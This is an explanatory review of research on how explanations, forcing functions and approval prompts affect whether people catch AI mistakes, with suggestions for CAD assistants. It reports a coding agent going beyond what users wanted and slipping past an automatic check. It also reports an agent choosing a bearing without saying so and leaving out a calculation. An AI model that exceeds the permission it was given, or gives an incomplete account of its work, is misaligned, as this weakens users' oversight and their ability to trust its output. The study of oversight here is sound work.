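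An engineer can easily be an expert in one sense and a beginner in the other. One person who tried SimuLearn had more than 30 years in industry but gave up after 151 minutes because he felt he couldn't control the material. A study that sorted CAD users only by years of experience would count him as an expert.

### Always visible or on request?

An explanation that is always visible is easy to find but takes up space and attention. *Less or More* (2025) compared ways of explaining AI recommendations on very small devices. Eight participants said always-visible explanations were easy to access, while explanations that adapted to the situation got a mixed response. But one person complained about having to read a list of four often repetitive points. Designers would have more reason to complain in CAD, where a tool like CODA can produce dozens of suggestions for one sketch.

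Putting help behind a button avoids clutter, but some people never press it. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), people analysing data could ask for guidance on what to look at, and four participants in each of four groups never asked. *FeedQUAC* (2025) logged eight people using a tool that comments on their designs, either on request or automatically every three minutes. Seven used the automatic setting at least once. Both tools offered advice, which people may want more often than they want reasons. Neither log shows whether those who didn't ask needed help.

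Designers can also get explanations at the right moment without asking for them. Gmeiner and colleagues paired six more designers with guides who had already learned to use the same tool well. The guides answered questions, and also stepped in when a designer made a common mistake or said something like "I don't know" or "I assume". Software can't easily detect that kind of doubt, but its makers often know where users go wrong. Fusion could show the total load whenever somebody applies a load to several holes. The designer who hoped the load was being split evenly might never open a help page about it, but would probably notice a total of 36,000 newtons after typing 12,000.

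## Do explanations and approval steps help users catch mistakes?

In experiments, explanations helped people catch an AI system's mistakes when they made checking much quicker and when a wrong recommendation looked wrong. Otherwise, they often made people more likely to agree with the system, whether or not it was right. A designer who enters a force of 12,000 newtons and then sees a total of 36,000 has a good chance of catching the mistake, but most explanations and approval steps give users less evidence that something is wrong. Users also seem to catch few mistakes through approval requests that appear dozens of times a day.

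### What counts as catching a mistake

Users reviewing AI recommendations can make two kinds of mistake: accepting a wrong recommendation, called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one, called underreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept.

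In the invented example below, three designers each review 100 suggested constraints, of which 80 are right for the part and 20 are wrong.

| Designer | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Acceptance rate | Overreliance | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 80% | 10% | 96 |
| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 68 |
| C | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% | 80 |

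A and B have the same acceptance rate, but B accepts eight times as many wrong constraints. B would have done better to accept everything without looking, as C did.

Users' ratings of AI help can also be misleading. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI help with questions from a law school admission test. With explanations written by experts, 63% of people found the help useful, compared with 45% when the AI system showed only its answer and its confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people who reported more trust in an AI system also followed more of its wrong advice.

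A CAD company's logs can't show whether explanations and approval steps help designers catch mistakes, because they record which suggestions designers accepted but not which were wrong. Researchers therefore use tasks with known answers and control how often the AI system is wrong.

### Explanations that persuade

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI systems in those studies were much better at the task than the people were. In one study, people identified deceptive reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% with the AI system's help, while the system alone reached 87.0%. An explanation that simply persuaded people to agree with the system would have improved their accuracy, even though they would still have done no better than the system alone.

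Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI system were about equally good. The system correctly classified 84% of beer and book reviews as positive or negative, and answered 65% of the law school questions correctly. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Everyone who had AI help saw the system's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short argument for the answer.

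On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the system scored 84% alone, and people who saw the system's answer and confidence scored 89%. Adding an explanation of the answer gave 88%, which was no measurable improvement. On both the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

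Better explanations didn't solve the problem. For the reviews, explanations prepared by a person improved accuracy no more than ones generated by software. The researchers also tried showing evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often in those cases, as intended, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

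### Making people think first

If people accept advice too quickly, software could slow them down with features that researchers call cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), and one example is making a doctor consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* tested three ways of holding back an AI's suggestion, using photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. The analysis covered 199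 people.

| Result for the ingredient to remove | No AI help | Suggestion and explanation at once | With a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct choice across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI help still did best on the questions the system got wrong. Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. The system was right on three quarters of them, and the figures imply that people chose correctly on about 72% of those without forcing and 67% with it, so forcing also made people reject some good advice.

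People also rated the software as more complex when it included a forcing function. None of the three versions was significantly better than the others, so the experiment can't show whether waiting works as well as deciding first.

A CAD assistant could ask for the intended bolt spacing before suggesting where to put the holes in a plate. That would be worthwhile for a few important choices, but most designers wouldn't put up with it for every constraint. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes the same difficulty with AI writing tools, where too little friction doesn't make people think and too much can tire them or reduce their trust.

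### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they expect to gain. In many earlier experiments, checking took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to bother.

In five studies testing this, 731 people solved mazes, each with four possible exits, with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the system's route, highlighted on the maze. When the system chose the wrong exit, its route went through a wall. The second and third studies reused results from earlier ones.

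| Study | What the researchers varied | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the maze | 340 | The highlighted route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | Highlighted route or written directions | 170 | Written directions did no better than no explanation |
| 3 | How obvious the wall crossing was | 31 | Overreliance fell to zero when the route turned blue after the wall |
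| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | 114 | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| 5 | How much value people placed on explanations | 76 | People valued them more for hard mazes, and when they were easy to follow |

In a small maze, anyone can find the exit quickly without help. In a maze of 50 by 50 squares, following a highlighted line is much easier than searching for a route. Written directions such as "left, up, right" give the same route, but they save much less effort because the reader has to trace each step. This somewhat supports CODA's choice to animate the drawing instead of describing a constraint in words.

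The zero in the third study comes from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions. Even if all 45 decisions were independent, the true rate could still be about 6%.

To change the blue line's colour at the right point, the software had to detect that the route had crossed a wall, so it could have rejected the route on its own. The same is true of a CAD program that can detect colliding parts. Highlighting is more useful when the software can show a consequence but can't judge it, such as where the plate's holes would end up.

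### Why the results conflict

The effort of checking explains part of the difference. A beer review takes a few seconds to read, so highlighting its most positive phrases saves little effort. Tracing a route through a large maze by eye takes much longer, so an explanation can save more.

The experiments also differed in what the explanation for a wrong answer looked like. A negative review may open with praise, and an AI system that wrongly calls the review positive can highlight that praise, which is really in the text and does support the answer. In the maze experiment, the explanation for every wrong answer showed something visibly impossible. In the meal experiment, the system made mistakes by failing to recognise an ingredient, so the clue was an ingredient missing from its list, which is easy to overlook.

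Most reasons an assistant gives for a constraint resemble the highlighted praise. For example, "All four holes measure 8 mm" is true whether or not the holes should stay the same size. "At a width of 160 mm, these holes will be 130 mm apart" is more like the route through the maze, because anyone who knows where the bolts go can see that the spacing is wrong.

How well people already know the task also matters. On the book reviews, explaining the AI system's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people judged correctly by themselves, and everyone learned after each answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the system make obvious mistakes and learned to ignore it. Designers seldom get such quick feedback, since a bad constraint may not cause a problem until somebody resizes the part.

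The findings on written explanations are harder to reconcile. In the maze tasks, written explanations neither reduced nor increased overreliance. In the 2025 experiment with student records, they made people much more likely to switch to the AI system's answer, and people new to AI switched almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. The maze explanations were lists of turns, which may be less persuasive than a paragraph of reasons. Language models write paragraphs of reasons, so the student records result is probably more relevant to CAD assistants.

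None of these experiments used CAD. The closest evidence comes from a small test of CADModelScope, in which three of the four people using its clusters accepted operations that didn't belong in them.

### When is a check worth the time?

The idea behind the maze experiments can be written as a simple rule. A check pays for itself when

cost of the check < error rate × chance of detection × cost of a missed error

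Suppose 5% of an assistant's edits are wrong, a check catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each missed mistake leads to 30 minutes of rework. Checking an edit then prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 minutes of rework, so it saves time overall only if the check takes less than 1.2 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, and the break-even time varies a great deal with the circumstances.

| Situation | Error rate | Chance of detection | Cost of a missed error | Longest check worth making |
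|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5% | 80% | 30 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| The mistake is easy to fix later | 5% | 80% | 2 minutes | 5 seconds |
| The file is about to go to a supplier | 5% | 80% | 8 hours | 19 minutes |
| The assistant is more reliable | 1% | 80% | 30 minutes | 14 seconds |
| The reviewer is tired | 5% | 20% | 30 minutes | 18 seconds |

An explanation can help by making a check faster or more likely to catch a mistake. If opening the sketch and reading its constraints takes three minutes, a designer in the first situation should skip the check. A 20-second animation that reveals mistakes just as well would be worth watching.

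The rule leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of the correct edits and spends six minutes redoing each one, this adds an average of 0.95 × 0.05 × 6, or about 0.3 minutes per edit. The longest check worth doing then falls from 1.2 minutes to about 0.9.

It also assumes that the person who checks is the one who suffers from mistakes. A designer who would lose 30 minutes to a mistake has a reason to spend a minute checking. If a machinist or a client would suffer instead, skipping the check may save the designer time but cause greater losses for everyone else. The maze bonuses suggest that people respond to what they stand to lose, so a company that wants careful checking has to allow time for it and give people a reason to do it.

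Finally, designers seldom know the error rate. Someone who has seen fifty good edits in a row may assume it is close to zero, and by the rule they would then be right to stop checking. But even at a 5% error rate, the chance of fifty good edits in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

### Checking an agent's work in Fusion

In their bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Tillämpning av artificiell intelligens inom mekanisk konstruktion* ("Application of artificial intelligence in mechanical design"), Brunzell, Edelvik and Olsson (2026) connected an AI agent to Fusion. They concluded that checking its output often took longer than building the geometry by hand, a result similar to Bricsys's account of users who checked everything and saved no time.

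The tasks were simple. The agent wrote scripts to create cubes, pyramids, cylinders and spheres, then to join two cubes and fit a cylinder into a hole. Finally, it selected bearings for a shaft. The agent often understood the overall request but made mistakes in dimensions, references and the order of operations, so the students had to inspect each new result.

The three students were the only participants. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure the time saved, so their main conclusion is an impression from their own work. That conclusion is believable for simple shapes, because an experienced user can model a cube in seconds and almost any check will take longer. It is much less informative about tasks that take a person an hour. The agent mostly ran on whichever language model its software selected. In a few tests with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, more scripts worked without repeated corrections.

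The bearing task shows what a check can miss. The students specified a shaft 40 mm in diameter with a bearing near each end, a sideways load of 1,000 N closer to the left bearing, and a load of 500 N along the shaft. The bearings had to last 100,000 hours at 1,500 revolutions per minute. The agent recommended an SKF 6208 bearing for both ends.

Brunzell and colleagues calculated that the left bearing carries about 667 N of the sideways load and all of the load along the shaft, so it needs a load rating of about 28.4 kN. The SKF 6208 is rated at 32.5 kN, which is enough. The right bearing carries only 333 N and needs a rating of about 6.9 kN. By the same formula, an SKF 6208 at that end would last 10.3 million hours, or nearly 1,200 years of continuous running. A smaller bearing rated at 13.8 kN would have been enough there.

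Someone who checked only that both bearings would last 100,000 hours would have approved them. That might have been fine, since engineers often use the same bearing at both ends and the request didn't specify the smallest one. But the agent had made a choice without mentioning it, and the students found it only by doing a calculation the agent had left out. They also had to ask where it got some of its values.

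Their most useful suggestion is to save scripts that somebody has already checked. If a script takes ten minutes to verify and a company uses it 50 times, checking averages 12 seconds per use. A designer would still need to check the numbers they enter, but not the whole construction. Saved scripts suit parts that recur with different dimensions, but help little with new kinds of parts.

### Approving by habit

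The best data on how people treat approval requests comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before many of these actions. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

If 97% of the commands are safe and useful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

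The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic check that uses a language model to judge each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a file was deleted. By the checking rule, they had little reason to look closely, and people working on their own projects might do better. But the catch rate would have to rise far above 13.6% before manual approval could be called a reliable safeguard.

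Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off.

Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. They probably reject some because they want a different approach, not because they found a mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch. It does suggest that they read the plans. There are fewer plans to review, and each describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which users can judge more easily than a line of code.

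Experienced users also seem to change how they supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent run without approving each step but interrupted it more often. They may be watching for trouble instead of answering every approval request, but interrupting more often doesn't prove that they interrupt at the right moments.

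### What carries over to CAD

Repetition probably has the same effect in design software. A designer who has approved 50 harmless fillets is unlikely to read the fifty-first request as carefully as the first. Fusion's recommended pattern of asking, confirming and executing has an advantage because the designer confirms a plan, which is the kind of request Claude Code's users push back on.

The catch rate could be higher in CAD because geometry is easier to inspect than a shell command. A designer would probably notice if half the plate disappeared. But the rate could also be lower. The planted commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, whereas an unwanted "equal" constraint isn't dangerous in itself and leaves the plate looking the same, so a designer could read the request carefully and still approve it.

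The automatic check's 89% result is even less likely to hold in design software. A language model can identify a command that deletes a database with little information about the project, but it would need the assembly or the designer's reasons to identify that the plate's holes should stay aligned with the bolts underneath.

A CAD company could use Anthropic's method to measure how often designers catch mistakes. It could give them a practice CAD model and a written brief, occasionally list a wrong edge in a confirmation message, and record how many notice. Running the test with and without explanations would also show whether the explanations help.

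### Fewer and better requests

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. An assistant that rounds four corners of a plate can highlight them and make one request for all four. But a single request that covers a fillet, a pocket and a row of holes makes a bad pocket easier to miss, even though it saves two clicks.

A better way to reduce approval requests is to base them on the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which Claude can read files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project without approval, because programmers can review those edits later through version control. Riskier actions, such as running shell commands, go to the automatic check.

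A CAD version might look like this:

| Action | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Measuring or viewing the part | Goes ahead |
| Adding a fillet as a separate feature | Goes ahead, then highlights the new feature |
| Adding a constraint that changes nothing on the screen | Shows how the part would behave at another size, then asks |
| Changing a dimension that other parts use | Lists the affected parts, then asks |
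| Sending a file or changing an order quantity | Asks every time |

CAD programs should probably let less through than Claude Code does, because removing an old edit can break later features.

Automatic checks of consequences are also imperfect. Anthropic's check missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite its history, and "Get this plate ready for machining" is just as vague about what is allowed. Anthropic says the system is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high, although its later experiment suggests that such review is rare.

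Automatic geometric checks can catch many mistakes before a designer reviews the result. Software can measure whether a hole goes all the way through, whether parts collide and whether a wall is thick enough, and its accuracy doesn't drop after 50 requests. The Chalmers students also recommend combining AI output with calculations and rule-based checks. If such checks cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, the longest worthwhile human check in the first example falls from 1.2 minutes to 14 seconds. The remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that geometric checks can't detect, such as holes that follow the wrong edge, so designers should spend those 14 seconds checking that the result matches their intentions, not measuring the holes again.

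Explanations can direct users' attention to possible mistakes if they make specific claims that users can check. Suppose the software recommends bearings for a shaft. If it explains, "I chose SKF 6208 bearings because they meet the required life," an engineer has little to question. It could instead say, "The left bearing needs 28.4 kN and the right one needs 6.9 kN, and I've used a 32.5 kN bearing for both." This takes a few seconds longer to read, but the engineer can immediately see that the right-hand bearing is much larger than it needs to be.
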